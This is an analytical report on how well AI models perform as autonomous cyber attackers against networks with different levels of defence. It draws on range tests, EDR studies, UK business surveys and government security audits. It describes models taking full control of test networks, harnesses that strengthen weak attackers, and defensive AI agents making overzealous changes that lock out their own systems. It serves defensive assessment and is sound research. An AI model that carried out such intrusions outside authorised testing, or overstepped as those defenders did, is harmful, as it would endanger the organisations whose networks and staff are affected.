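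The speed of detection didn't predict the outcome either. In the fastest detection on the enterprise range, alias2-mini detected the attacker after 8 minutes but still lost all 12 machines. In another enterprise run, Opus 4.6 never detected an attacker that took over the central account system in 84 minutes. Changing the preset passwords before the attack seemed to help most. In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, the attacker took over the defender's own management software, whose preset passwords were still in use.

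The researchers conclude that separating a network into parts protects it better than detecting and responding to an AI attacker in real time. Their evidence is weak, because the defenders were often bad at responding. Some locked themselves out of their own systems, and one caused five incidents by making overzealous security changes. An alert after 8 minutes is little use to a defender that responds with the wrong changes, but a competent analyst might have used it to end the attack. The defenders also had a half-hour head start, which makes prevention look like part of the live defence. A real company would have had months to change its passwords, but no warning of when the attack would begin.

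### A ranking that changed with added software

In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on the same company network, which had security logs and intrusion-detection sensors. Each model controlled one attacking machine without any supporting software. The firm scored how far each model got through seven stages, from reconnaissance to full administrator control, with and without a stolen employee login.

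Monitoring alone did not keep most of the models out. About two-thirds of them reliably gained a first foothold without a login, and four of the 18 reached full control in some part of the test. With the login, Claude Mythos took full control in every attempt. It was also the only model to succeed from outside without one.

Booz Allen uses the network's sensors and logs to check what the models achieved, and doesn't describe anyone acting on the alerts. So although it calls the network "defended", the network is most like an unmonitored firm that owns detection tools. Booz Allen repeated each test but doesn't say how many times. It also had no version of the network without monitoring, so we can't tell from its results whether the monitoring slowed any model down.

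Half of each model's published overall score comes from a separate test of finding flaws in software, so the scores are not success rates. The network half is also hard to interpret, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 without getting beyond stolen credentials, while GLM-5.2 reached full control and scored 47. The scoring may reward reliability across attempts, but readers can't check this without the individual results.

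Claude Sonnet 5, one of the weaker models, had come 15th with an overall score of 13, against 80 for Mythos. Booz Allen then connected it to an attack harness, which is software that gives a model tools and memory and helps it recover from mistakes. With the harness, Sonnet rivalled Mythos.

If one assessor tests a bare model against a staffed network and another tests the same model with a good harness against an unmonitored one, the difference in results could come entirely from the harness rather than the defences. Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI's general model declined one of Booz Allen's tasks, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. An assessor who counts a refusal as a failed attack would attribute the effect of the model's safeguards to the network's defences.

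Booz Allen claims in its report that "counter-AI playbooks", which include deceiving an automated attacker about what it has found, reduced attacker success by more than 95%. It doesn't say which network or models this involved, or how often the attackers had succeeded before. A fall from 100% to 5% would matter far more than a fall from 10% to 0.5%, though both are 95% reductions. The firm also published the figure alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks, so it has an interest in a high number. The claim may be right, but an assessor can't use it to adjust a test result.

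### Why "EDR present" is not one level

Knowing that a target has EDR isn't enough to tell how well it could detect an attack, although assessors often describe targets as if it were. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives a small example. For two weeks, AISI let several frontier models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access, and one found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in model fees.

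In an AISI exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which included sensors on the machines, flagged some of it. Both systems monitored the same platform during the same exercise, so the difference is better evidence about detection software than a comparison between two companies would be. AISI doesn't report what share of the activity the more advanced system flagged, and it didn't test whether anyone could have stopped the attack in time.

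The strength of a defence depends on its settings as well as its products. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran 20 automated attacks on an eight-machine network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial product. Defender XDR has more than 100 baseline settings. Microsoft advises customers to run new rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, and to watch for false alarms for 30 days before switching on blocking. Two firms with the same licence could therefore have quite different protection, depending on how far through that process they are.

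The product's behaviour also changed without any change to its settings. The researchers recorded 111 automatic blocking events during an attack on 18 May and 991 during one on the same network two days later. Alerts left over from earlier attacks may explain some of the increase, since the counts were much lower after the researchers began clearing old alerts between runs. In early trials, leftover alerts had made the product shut down later attacks so quickly that there was almost nothing to measure. An assessor who ran all the undefended tests in one week and all the defended ones in the next could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the defence.

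A count of blocks can also mislead. One rule that the AI defenders switched on to stop credential theft fired on harmless Windows processes and not on the attacker's tools. A blocked action also doesn't necessarily end an attack. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which makes the attacking software they used, and they tested only one EDR product. They cite earlier work in which most of eleven commercial EDR products neither blocked nor logged most of the attacks.

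For a test result to be interpretable, the assessor would need to record not just that EDR was present but also the product and test dates, which rules block and which only log, how much the software is allowed to do automatically, and who reads the alerts.

### Results that are still missing

AISI is well placed to fill the gap because it has tested many models on the same ranges. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the institute was already building harder evaluations with active defences. The results AISI published in July and December still came from ranges with no reported defenders, so it has yet to publish results from the defended ranges it announced in April.

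The developers' system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) don't fill this gap either. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes range testing by AISI. *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital that quotes the findings, reports that Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts and that AISI judged it capable of attacking small enterprise networks with weak security. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports no test against a network with a working security team.

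Irregular's evasion challenges come closer to testing a model against a working defence, because they are designed to measure whether the model can complete a task while detection tools such as EDR monitor it. Astra's almost unchanged score of 52% is therefore one of the few published results that depend on detection, though Irregular doesn't describe a responder who adapts to what the model does.

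Over the same period, performance on longer attacks improved sharply. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage operations, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it solved nine of the ten at least once. If both trends continued, AI would become much more dangerous to unmonitored firms, while the danger to firms with staffed defences would grow more slowly, but this is only a guess from two benchmarks, one of them very small.

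Irregular says Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", but that doesn't settle how much a stronger defence changes an AI attacker's results. *FrontierCyber* explains that the benchmark fixes the conditions of each run so that models face the same test, which leaves little room for a security team that reacts differently each time.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

To measure the effect of defence, an assessor would keep the network, model, harness, token budget and starting point the same and change only how the network is defended. Five levels of defence would cover the three defender tiers and separate the effect of software from the effect of people.

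| Level | Software | People | What the step up from the previous level measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No detection tools | None | Starting point |
| 2 | EDR that only records and alerts | Nobody reads the alerts | Whether the presence of EDR changes the attacker's behaviour |
| 3 | EDR that also blocks automatically | Nobody reads the alerts | Automatic blocking |
| 4 | As level 3 | Analysts in office hours | Part-time monitoring |
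| 5 | As level 3 | Analysts day and night, with authority to isolate machines | Night and weekend cover |

Attacks should start at random times of the week, because levels 4 and 5 are identical at some times, such as Tuesday mornings. The analysts should not know when an attack is coming. Simulated employees should use the network throughout, both to produce the false alarms that real analysts deal with and to reveal whether a defender "won" by disconnecting everyone. Commercial EDR can change from day to day, so the assessor should randomly interleave runs at the five levels. The assessor should also reset the network and the EDR product's alerts after each run.

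The assessor would record whether the attack succeeded, when the defenders noticed it, how many machines they lost and whether the model refused to continue. The assessor could give the model initial access in only half the runs, to show how much of any protection comes from keeping the attacker out. Repeating the runs on a better-patched copy of the network would show whether a night shift helps more or less when prevention is good.

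Suppose the attacker succeeds at a rate of *p*₁ against one level and *p*₂ against another. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real difference), the number of runs needed at each level is roughly

8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

An assessor needs about 20 runs at each defensive level to distinguish success rates of 80% and 40%. Detecting a drop from 60% to 30% takes about 40 runs per level, and detecting a drop from 60% to 50% takes nearly 400. An assessor using AISI's usual ten attempts would detect only very large effects, such as five successes against one level and none against another. Comparing the levels separately with and without initial access would require a set of runs for each condition.

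The AI attacker would probably cost far less than the human analysts defending against it. At AISI's July estimate of $85 for a full run with a Claude model, 40 runs at each of five levels would cost about $17,000, though newer models or larger budgets could cost more. If each attack lasted six hours, the 40 runs at level 5 alone would need 240 hours of staffing for each analyst position, and the analysts would have to rotate so that they didn't memorise the attack. AI defenders would be cheaper, but results on the enterprise range depended heavily on which one the assessor picked.

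## How are cyber defences distributed among businesses?

Most British businesses have malware protection, a firewall and backups, but about half report no security monitoring. Official surveys measure these preventive controls fairly well. They give much less detail on monitoring, and hardly any on who is on duty at night, so they are a weak basis for sorting firms into defender tiers.

### How the UK survey works

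The best source is the Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which the polling company Ipsos ran for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office between August and December 2025. Ipsos drew businesses at random from a commercial database and kept calling each one until it had a result or had tried at least seven times. It interviewed 2,112 businesses, 96% of them by telephone. Interviewers asked to speak to the senior person most responsible for cyber security and read out lists of controls for that person to confirm or deny.

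Random selection is the survey's main strength. Many other surveys in this field recruit online or cover only organisations that employ IT specialists, so they miss most small firms. The UK survey still leaves out sole traders, businesses with no IT, and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities.

Large businesses (250 or more employees) make up about 1% of UK employers. A proportional sample would have included about 20 of them, too few to analyse, so Ipsos interviewed 155. It then weighted the answers to match the population of businesses. Micro businesses (1 to 9 employees) provided 55% of the interviews but count for 81% of the overall result. Small businesses (10 to 49) count for 16% and medium ones (50 to 249) for 3%.

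### What businesses report having

DSIT and the Home Office found that basic prevention, such as malware protection, is common. Among businesses, 74% had firewalls covering their whole network and 73% restricted administrator rights to specific users. Fewer required two-factor login for any of their systems (47%) or had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days (34%).

The figures for monitoring are lower. The survey's summary gives 30% for user monitoring, while its detailed table of controls gives 33%. Both figures describe the same interviews, so the difference can't be sampling error, and "about three in ten" is as precise as the survey allows. A separate question found that 32% had used tools designed for security monitoring, such as intrusion detection systems, in the past year. In total, 48% reported user monitoring, security monitoring tools or both.

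If 32% of businesses use monitoring tools, 30% to 33% monitor users and 48% do at least one, then 14% to 17% do both. This small group probably includes most of the firms that take monitoring seriously.

The next table shows the main results by business size. The column for businesses with fewer than 50 employees is calculated from the overall figures and the survey's weights.

| Measure | Under 50 employees (calculated) | Medium | Large | All businesses |
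|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | 46% | 79% | 90% | 47% |
| Policy of updating within 14 days | 33% | 56% | 73% | 34% |
| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 23% | 51% | 70% | 24% |
| Monitoring tools or user monitoring | 47% | 80% | 91% | 48% |
| Formal incident response plan | 23% | 57% | 76% | 25% |
| External security provider | 47% | 70% | 42% | 48% |

In every row, the figure for all businesses is within two percentage points of the figure for those with fewer than 50 employees, so the overall results effectively describe small firms. If every large business without an incident response plan wrote one, the national figure would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point.

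Defences vary by sector as well as size. In finance and insurance, 53% of businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 49% in information and communication, although the survey covered only 101 and 81 firms in those sectors, respectively. An assessor who knows that a target is a small insurance broker should probably expect it to be better prepared than the average business of its size.

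Prevention has also been improving faster than other defences. The share of businesses using two-factor login rose from 40% to 47% in a year, mainly because more micro businesses adopted it. The survey does not list user monitoring among the controls that increased. Planning declined among small businesses, where the share that had carried out a cyber risk assessment fell from 48% to 41%, cancelling out the previous year's rise.

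### Controls come in bundles

The share of businesses with all five Cyber Essentials areas in place, 24%, is lower than the share with any one of them. To count, a business had to report malware protection, firewalls, restricted administrator rights, security controls on its own devices and the 14-day update policy. The update policy is the least common of the five, at 34%, so the combined figure could not be higher than that.

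If businesses adopted these controls independently of one another, multiplying the five rates together would give the share that has all of them:

0.81 × 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.61 × 0.34 ≈ 0.09.

The real share is more than two and a half times as high. About 70% of the businesses with an update policy also have the other four controls, so good prevention is concentrated in a minority of firms. A test network based on an average firm, with each control set to its national rate, would therefore resemble few real firms. Two networks, one with most of the controls and one with few, would represent British businesses better.

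The 24% figure may be too high. It counts firms that have a policy of installing updates within 14 days, whether or not they follow it, and it leaves out two-factor login, which the Cyber Essentials scheme requires for cloud services, so some of these firms would fail certification. Only 5% of businesses said they held the certificate, rising to 12% of small businesses and 35% of large ones. Many firms that could pass have presumably never applied, since only 17% of businesses had heard of the scheme.

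### Weighting by employees instead of firms

A quarter of businesses have a formal incident response plan, but more than a quarter of employees work for a business that has one, because large firms employ far more people each and are much more likely to have a plan. Reweighting the figure by employment shows how large the difference is.

The calculation needs a rate for each size of business. DSIT and the Home Office report 21% for micro, 57% for medium and 76% for large businesses. An overall rate of 25% implies a rate of about 36% for small businesses, though rounding could shift this estimate by several points.

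It also needs the number of employees in each size class. DSIT and the Home Office use the official count of 1,417,730 businesses with employees, divided by size in the proportions given above. The average headcounts in the table below are illustrative assumptions, not official figures.

| Size | Share of businesses | Assumed average headcount | Resulting share of employees | Have a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
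| Micro | 81% | 4 | 17% | 21% |
| Small | 16% | 20 | 16% | 36% |
| Medium | 3% | 100 | 15% | 57% |
| Large | 1% | 1,000 | 51% | 76% |

Multiplying each plan rate by the share of employees and adding up the results gives

0.17 × 21% + 0.16 × 36% + 0.15 × 57% + 0.51 × 76% ≈ 57%.

25% of businesses have a plan, but on these assumptions about 57% of employees work for a business that has one. Weighting by employees roughly doubles the figure on any reasonable assumption. The least certain input is the average size of a large business. Halving it to 500 lowers the 57% to 51%, and doubling it to 2,000 raises the result to 64%. Rounding in the official shares has a similar effect, because "1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. Even if every large business had only 250 employees, the minimum for its class, the result would be about 46%.

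Answers from only 155 large businesses also carry half the weight in the reweighted 57%, though they hardly affect the original 25%. The margin of error on the 76% for large businesses is about 7 percentage points either way, which by itself could move the reweighted figure by almost 4 points.

The right figure depends on the question. The first applies when an attacker picks businesses at random, and the second when someone asks how many people work at prepared businesses. Using the first figure to answer that question makes the economy look much less prepared than it is.

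### A closer look at larger firms

A second official survey covers only medium and large businesses and high-income charities. For its *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), DSIT interviewed 521 businesses in the summer of 2025, and it aims to interview the same organisations each year. The survey found that 66% of medium businesses and 82% of large ones monitored user activity in some way, and that 67% of businesses had used security monitoring tools.

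DSIT warns that the two surveys ask different questions and their results are not comparable, so these percentages can't simply fill gaps in the first table, but they support the table's general pattern. Monitoring is much more common among larger firms, but a third of medium businesses, some with more than 200 employees, reported no monitoring of users.

The repeat interviews are more revealing. Of the organisations that had no monitoring tools at their first interview, 40% reported having them at the second. Of those that had started with such tools, 19% no longer reported them. If those rates continued, the overall share would settle at

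40 / (40 + 19) ≈ 68%,

which is close to the 67% of businesses that the latest survey found. A national figure can therefore look stable while many individual organisations move in and out of it.

Some of that movement must be real, since organisations buy tools, cancel contracts and lose employees who knew how to use them. But a different person may have answered the second time, or the same person may have understood the question differently. DSIT says it needs further work to explain why some activities fluctuate more than others. Either way, an assessor who learns that a company reported monitoring tools last year should not be too confident that it has them now.

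Organisations that had suffered a damaging incident were especially likely to take up monitoring. They adopted monitoring tools at 2.9 times the rate they dropped them, compared with 1.2 times for organisations that had reported no incident. Firms may improve their monitoring after an attack, but the two groups may also have differed beforehand, since an organisation that notices incidents was probably already paying more attention.

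### What the answers can't establish

All of these figures come from what businesses told interviewers, and nobody checked their systems. In micro businesses, the person answering was usually a chief executive, an owner or another senior manager, and only 3% had a specific IT role. A senior manager may know that the firm pays for security software without knowing what it does. When asked about security certificates, 18% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had one.

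DSIT and Home Office also warn that organisations may give answers that make them look good. Only 7% of the businesses that Ipsos tried to reach completed an interview, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible contacts. The adjusted rate was 27% before the pandemic. The researchers cite earlier work that found only a weak connection between low response rates and biased samples. Still, managers who agree to a 24-minute interview about cyber security are probably more interested in it than those who decline. Both problems would tend to make defences look better than they are.

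Sampling error is smaller. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points for all businesses and 8.5 for large ones. Readers who take a single percentage from the survey's summary are likely to miss these margins. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* found the statistics clear and insightful overall, but criticised the presentation of uncertainty as too complicated for users to grasp fully.

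A more basic difficulty is that the survey questions don't match the tiers. Interviewers asked whether the business had "any monitoring of user activity" and whether it had used security monitoring tools in the past 12 months. A firm that installed an intrusion detection system during that period but never checked it could truthfully answer yes to the second question. None of the questions about controls covers who reads the alerts or at what hours. They don't cover EDR either, so the 81% of businesses with up-to-date malware protection could have anything from free antivirus software to EDR on every machine.

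The longer interviews that accompany the survey suggest that many tools go unmonitored. DSIT and Home Office report that organisations typically had software for monitoring phishing (fraudulent emails and websites) but rarely used it to track or analyse attacks. The IT team at one healthcare charity had not been tracking phishing emails, and learned that they were increasing because staff kept reporting them. The 44 interviews are not a representative sample, but they describe the same problem as the firm whose alerts go to a forgotten mailbox.

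Similarly, most of the organisations interviewed had some sort of incident plan, but few had tested it thoroughly. A small business kept a plan in its staff handbook that it had never tested, and a large manufacturer worried that its own was neither complete nor tested. One large entertainment company had rehearsed a ransomware attack as a role-playing game, which raised useful questions for its IT department. A plan is also useful only once somebody notices the intruder, so the 76% of large businesses that have one are not necessarily in the staffed tier, or even the monitored one.

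### Where outside providers fit

The biggest uncertainty in the tiers comes from the 48% of businesses that have an external security provider. Large businesses are the least likely to have one, probably because they employ their own specialists. Medium businesses are the most likely (70%), followed by small ones (64%). Whether a firm has a provider therefore doesn't show how well defended it is compared with other firms.

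In interviews, organisations described different services from what the survey calls "an outsourced provider that manages your cyber security". A medium-sized construction company said its provider looked for vulnerabilities and fixed them. That work is preventive, so the company could still be unmonitored at night. Other organisations with small teams valued providers because they could monitor systems or step in outside working hours. Some of these organisations could belong in the staffed tier, like the accountancy practice with the hired night watch.

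Round-the-clock monitoring also comes up in the interviews for the longitudinal survey, where DSIT reports that some organisations get it from specialist security providers. The interviews show that some medium-sized organisations buy this service, but they can't show how common it is.

Businesses that use outside providers could also answer questions about monitoring incorrectly, in either direction. An owner who has handed everything to a provider may say that the business does no monitoring when the provider watches its systems every night. Another may assume that the provider monitors the systems when the contract covers only updates and backups.

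### A rough share for each tier

The unmonitored tier is the easiest to estimate. In the main survey, 52% of businesses reported neither monitoring tools nor user monitoring. That is the unmonitored share if every business that reported monitoring also reads the results, though it could be a little lower because some of the 52% may have a provider that monitors for them. A stricter assumption is that only the 14% to 17% of businesses that reported both kinds of monitoring regularly review alerts, which would put the unmonitored share at about 85%. The true share is probably between the two, since some firms with only one kind of monitoring will use it properly and some with both will not.

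The surveys contain almost no data on the staffed tier, so any range for its share of businesses depends on guesses about each size of business. A low estimate might include half of large businesses, a tenth of medium ones and one in a hundred of the smaller firms with an outside provider, which comes to about 1% of all businesses. A high estimate might include every large business, half of the medium ones and one in six of the smaller firms with a provider, or about 10% in total. Most of the businesses in the high estimate are small firms with a provider, so the tier's share depends mainly on the terms of their contracts.

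The monitored tier is whatever remains.

| Defender tier | Rough share of UK businesses with employees | Support from the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | 50–85% | Weak: the lower end follows from reported monitoring, the upper end from an assumption about who reads alerts |
| Monitored | 10–45% | Very weak: it inherits the errors in the other two |
| Staffed | 1–10% | Almost none: neither survey provides a count of round-the-clock cover |

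The shares must add up to 100%, so they can't all be at the top or all at the bottom of their ranges. One plausible combination is 70% unmonitored, 25% monitored and 5% staffed, but many others fit the surveys about as well. The surveys also cover only the UK, and the shares could be quite different in a country with stricter rules or a different mix of large and small firms.

If we assume the same headcounts as before, the 52% of businesses that reported no monitoring employ only about a quarter of the workforce. An unmonitored network therefore reasonably represents the typical British business, but probably not the typical British employee's workplace.

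Most of the uncertainty in these ranges comes from what the interviewers didn't ask, so a larger sample would narrow them only a little. Adding questions about night cover and the authority to isolate machines would narrow them much more.

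## How well defended are governments and critical infrastructure?

Evidence from Australia, the UK and the US doesn't support placing government networks at the top of the defensive scale. Only 22% of Australian federal bodies reached the maturity level their government requires of its departments. Independent reviewers found weak monitoring in UK departments' most important systems, and watchdogs rated several large US agencies ineffective in recent audits. The US also rates the departments that oversee water supply and healthcare, but those ratings don't cover the water utilities and hospitals themselves.

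### Australia's scores before and after a stricter standard

Every year, the Australian Signals Directorate surveys federal bodies, from government departments to government-owned companies. In 2025, 180 of them (94%) took part. The share that reached Maturity Level 2 or higher on the Essential Eight was 25% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025.

To reach Level 2 in all eight strategies, a body must, among other things, use multi-factor login that resists phishing and block a list of programs that Microsoft considers easy to misuse. This level has been mandatory since July 2022 for a group of bodies that includes the departments, and 101 of that group answered the survey. Only about 40 bodies (22% of 180) reached Level 2, so even if all of them were in that group, at least 60 of the 101 fell short of a rule that was three years old.

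Bodies can also use compensating controls to reach it. For example, a department with an old payroll server that no longer receives updates might cut the server off from the rest of its network. But the survey relies on the department's own judgement of whether that protects the server as well as patching would.

The scores for the individual strategies help to explain the fall in 2024.

| Share of bodies at Level 2 or higher | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
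|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Application control (only approved programs run) | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Restricted administrator rights | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| User application hardening | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Patching applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Patching operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Restricting Microsoft Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
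| All eight | 25% | 15% | 22% |

Multi-factor login fell the furthest. Before November 2023, the standard didn't specify which kinds of proof counted, and some bodies used security questions. The new version requires something the user has as well as something the user knows. A ministry that asked for a password and a security question could therefore pass in 2023 and fail in 2024 without changing its login page. The agency also moved Microsoft's block list from Level 3 down to Level 2 and changed which data bodies must back up.

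In all three years, the overall score was just under two-thirds of the lowest score for any single strategy. The next lowest score in 2024 was 31%, for administrator rights, so the overall score would have been about 20% without the new login rule if the same pattern had held. By this rough estimate, the login rule explains about half of the fall from 25% to 15%. Other new requirements probably explain much of the rest, but some defences may actually have weakened. Both patching scores rose in 2024, even though the agency had also revised the patching deadlines.

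The agency tightened the standard because attackers had changed their methods. Security questions never gave much protection against convincing fake websites, so the 25% figure for 2023 probably made government networks look safer than they were.

### Logs, plans and old systems

The survey's figures for detection and response look much better than the maturity scores. In 2025, 90% of bodies had a central system for collecting logs, and 90% had an incident response plan, up from 86% a year earlier. Collecting logs in one place makes them easier to analyse but doesn't mean anyone reads them, whether during the day or overnight. The agency still recommends that bodies prioritise effective logging.

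Old technology makes preventive controls harder to apply. In 2025, 59% of bodies said legacy systems had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71% in 2024. Vendors often stop issuing security updates for such systems, so even a department that patches well may have no fix to install. An intruder may also be able to use a compromised old system to reach newer ones.

A national security agency may notice an intrusion for a government body, which is an advantage most small firms lack. The Australian Signals Directorate warned government bodies of possible malicious activity 223 times in 2025. Such a warning could reach a body that doesn't read its own alerts, but it helps only if it arrives before the attacker has finished and someone acts on it.

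Federal bodies reported nearly all of these results themselves. The agency carried out only seven full maturity assessments during the year. It also scans every federal body's internet-facing systems, which provides an independent but narrow check. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of servers with effective website encryption fell by three percentage points, mostly because the agency got better at finding badly configured servers. A score can therefore fall because the assessor detects more problems, as well as because the standard changed.

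### What reviewers found in the UK

The UK has moved from self-assessment towards outside review. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that officials used departments' own answers to estimate that 25% of government organisations met minimum standards in 2022. The auditors call those data limited and subjective.

The government replaced that exercise with a scheme called GovAssure. In its first year, from April 2023 to July 2024, 35 departments and other public bodies chose 72 IT systems that were critical to their most important services. They assessed these systems themselves, and independent reviewers then assessed 58 of them. The results showed low maturity in several basic controls, including protective monitoring, response planning and keeping track of equipment.

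Low maturity in monitoring doesn't mean nobody was watching, so these systems could belong in either the unmonitored or the monitored tier. But the finding makes it hard to assume a critical government system has a capable team on duty all night. There is also reason for caution about Australia's 90% for incident response plans, because response planning was one of the UK's weak points when outsiders assessed it, though the two countries may differ.

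GovAssure probably makes government systems as a whole look better defended than they are, because departments chose their most critical systems and the scheme left out legacy technology. Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024 and gave 63 of them the most serious risk rating. The National Audit Office found that the government had no detailed assessment of how vulnerable these systems were to attack. The review also excluded systems that hold information classified as secret or above, which may be much better defended, so its findings don't apply to intelligence networks.

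Staff shortages make round-the-clock cover difficult. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security roles in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff, and several departments had more than half of these posts empty. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes at least five people working 37 hours each, before holidays and sickness. A department with ten posts and five vacancies could do this only if its whole team did nothing else. If it had the budget, it could pay a provider to cover nights instead.

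The UK government had aimed to be "significantly hardened" against cyber attack by 2025, but the auditors concluded that it had not improved fast enough to get there. Its *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) calls the risk to the public sector "critically high". It also accepts that the government won't keep an earlier strategy's promise to make all government organisations resilient to known attack methods by 2030. The plan relies on GovAssure's first-year results, so it confirms the government's view of the problem but adds no new measurement.

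### What inspectors general found in the US

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires a yearly security evaluation of every US federal agency. An inspector general, the agency's independent watchdog, tests a representative subset of its systems and rates its security programme from level 1 to level 5. Level 4, "managed and measurable", normally counts as effective.

The last government-wide compilation is the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024) from CIGIE, the inspectors general's council. About 60% of roughly 85 agencies had effective security programmes throughout those years. Large agencies did much worse. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'* reports a count by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Of 23 large civilian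 agencies, 18 had ineffective programmes in 2021 and 15 did in 2022, so only 22% and 35% had effective ones. Small agencies outnumber large ones by more than two to one, so they dominate the overall figure, just as small firms dominate the British business survey.

Large businesses in the British survey reported more controls than small ones, but CIGIE found that effectiveness was about 45% higher at small agencies than at the largest ones. CIGIE did not investigate the cause, but suspects that large agencies with many divisions find it harder to apply controls everywhere.

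Another possible explanation is that inspectors can call a small agency effective below level 4 if its mission is narrow and a higher level wouldn't be worth the cost. Across the five areas they rate, small agencies averaged about 3.2 and large ones 3.1, a much smaller gap than the verdicts suggest. An AI attacker might therefore find one "effective" agency much harder to break into than another.

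### How a new formula lowers a rating

The US also changed its scoring in 2023. Inspectors used to give each area of security the level that came up most often among its individual measures. Take an area in which an agency scores level 4 on four measures and level 2 on three. The old method gives it level 4. The new method takes the average,

(4 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 7 ≈ 3.1,

which is well below level 4 although nothing about the agency has changed. Inspectors can still depart from the calculated score if they explain why.

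Ratings also depend on which measures inspectors use. In 2022, inspectors began to base their ratings largely on 20 core measures instead of the 57 they had used the year before. Effectiveness ratings rose by 12% among large agencies and fell by 9% among the rest, while the overall share of agencies rated effective hardly changed.

The Federal Reserve Board, which runs the US central bank, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rating fell because the scoring method became stricter or because defences became weaker. The rating of its information security program fell from 4 in fiscal 2024 to 3 in 2025 and 2 in 2026. In the *2025 Audit of the Board's Information Security Program* (2025), which covered the first drop, the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General acknowledged that the Board had taken some steps to strengthen its security that year. Bracken (2026), in *Fed watchdog pushes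 central bank toward more streamlined IT operations*, reports that the inspector general attributed the decline partly to a scoring method that makes high ratings harder to achieve. But the inspector general also found real problems, such as inconsistently enforced policies and divisions that run their own IT outside central control.

Anyone who changes a maturity standard could remove much of this uncertainty by scoring the same year under both the old and new rules. The difference between the two scores would be the effect of the rule change. Without such a comparison, an assessor should not treat the Board's fall from 4 to 2, or Australia's fall from 25% to 15%, as a measure of how much easier an attack has become.

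### Good at responding, weaker at noticing

The American ratings score response separately from prevention and detection, which makes them more useful than a single score. Large agencies averaged 3.58 for incident response and 2.96 for detection in 2020–2023. Newer audits of individual agencies show a similar gap. *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still 'not effective,' watchdog says* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the IRS was effective at responding and recovering in fiscal 2026 but fell short on protection and detection. The Small Business Administration was below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas in fiscal 2025 but earned the top rating for incident response, according to FedScoop.

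An agency that responds very well to incidents but detects them poorly might still fail to stop a quiet attacker. The detection rating measures detection imperfectly, because it covers how well an agency tracks its vulnerabilities and overall security as well as threats. A narrower measure, for detecting and analysing incidents, supports the same conclusion. It fell by 6% between 2021 and 2023, while 18 of the 20 core measures improved.

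The tax agency also had gaps in prevention. In six of the seven systems its auditors sampled, it hadn't fixed critical vulnerabilities within the required 30 days. Attackers can study such flaws once they are public, so an AI model wouldn't need to be able to discover new ones.

Official requirements are a poor guide to what agencies do. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than 75% of federal civilian agencies missed a deadline for securing their cloud services. CISA, which issued the order, can't force them to comply. Agencies can hardly patch or monitor devices they don't know they have, yet GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only seven of 22 large civilian agencies had met all the requirements for listing their networked devices two years after the first deadline.

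Audits also have weaknesses. MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs disputed its fiscal 2025 result, saying the audit did not fully reflect the current state of its security. Agencies and inspectors have also told GAO that the measures should take more account of an agency's size, staffing and risks.

| Evidence | Who gives the rating | How much outsiders checked |
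|---|---|---|
| Australian survey, 2025 | Each body rates itself | Seven full assessments, plus scans of internet-facing systems |
| UK GovAssure, 2023–24 | Departments, then independent reviewers | 58 of 72 critical systems |
| US FISMA evaluations, up to fiscal 2026 | Inspectors general | A representative subset of each agency's systems |

None of these ratings measures whether defenders would catch a live attacker. Australia has a programme that comes closer to testing this. Specialists imitate a sophisticated intruder on an important network and try to stay hidden. Results from such exercises would help calibrate AI tests, but governments have good reason to keep them secret. The Australian Signals Directorate doesn't even name the organisations in its survey, because naming them could make them targets.

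### Water and hospitals

EPA OIG (2026) rated the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees drinking water, at level 4 for fiscal 2025. HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services Compliance* reports that the US health department's programme was "Not Effective" for the sixth year in a row. These ratings don't show that water utilities are better defended than hospitals, because the inspectors examined the departments' own systems rather than the sectors they oversee.

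Incidents offer some direct evidence of how well operators are defended. In July 2026, attackers disrupted operations in the water sector by changing passwords, which disconnected the small industrial computers that control physical equipment. GAO cites the case as an example of the growing threat to networked devices. It shows that attackers can reach such controllers, but one case can't show how many utilities share the weakness or whether small ones are more exposed.

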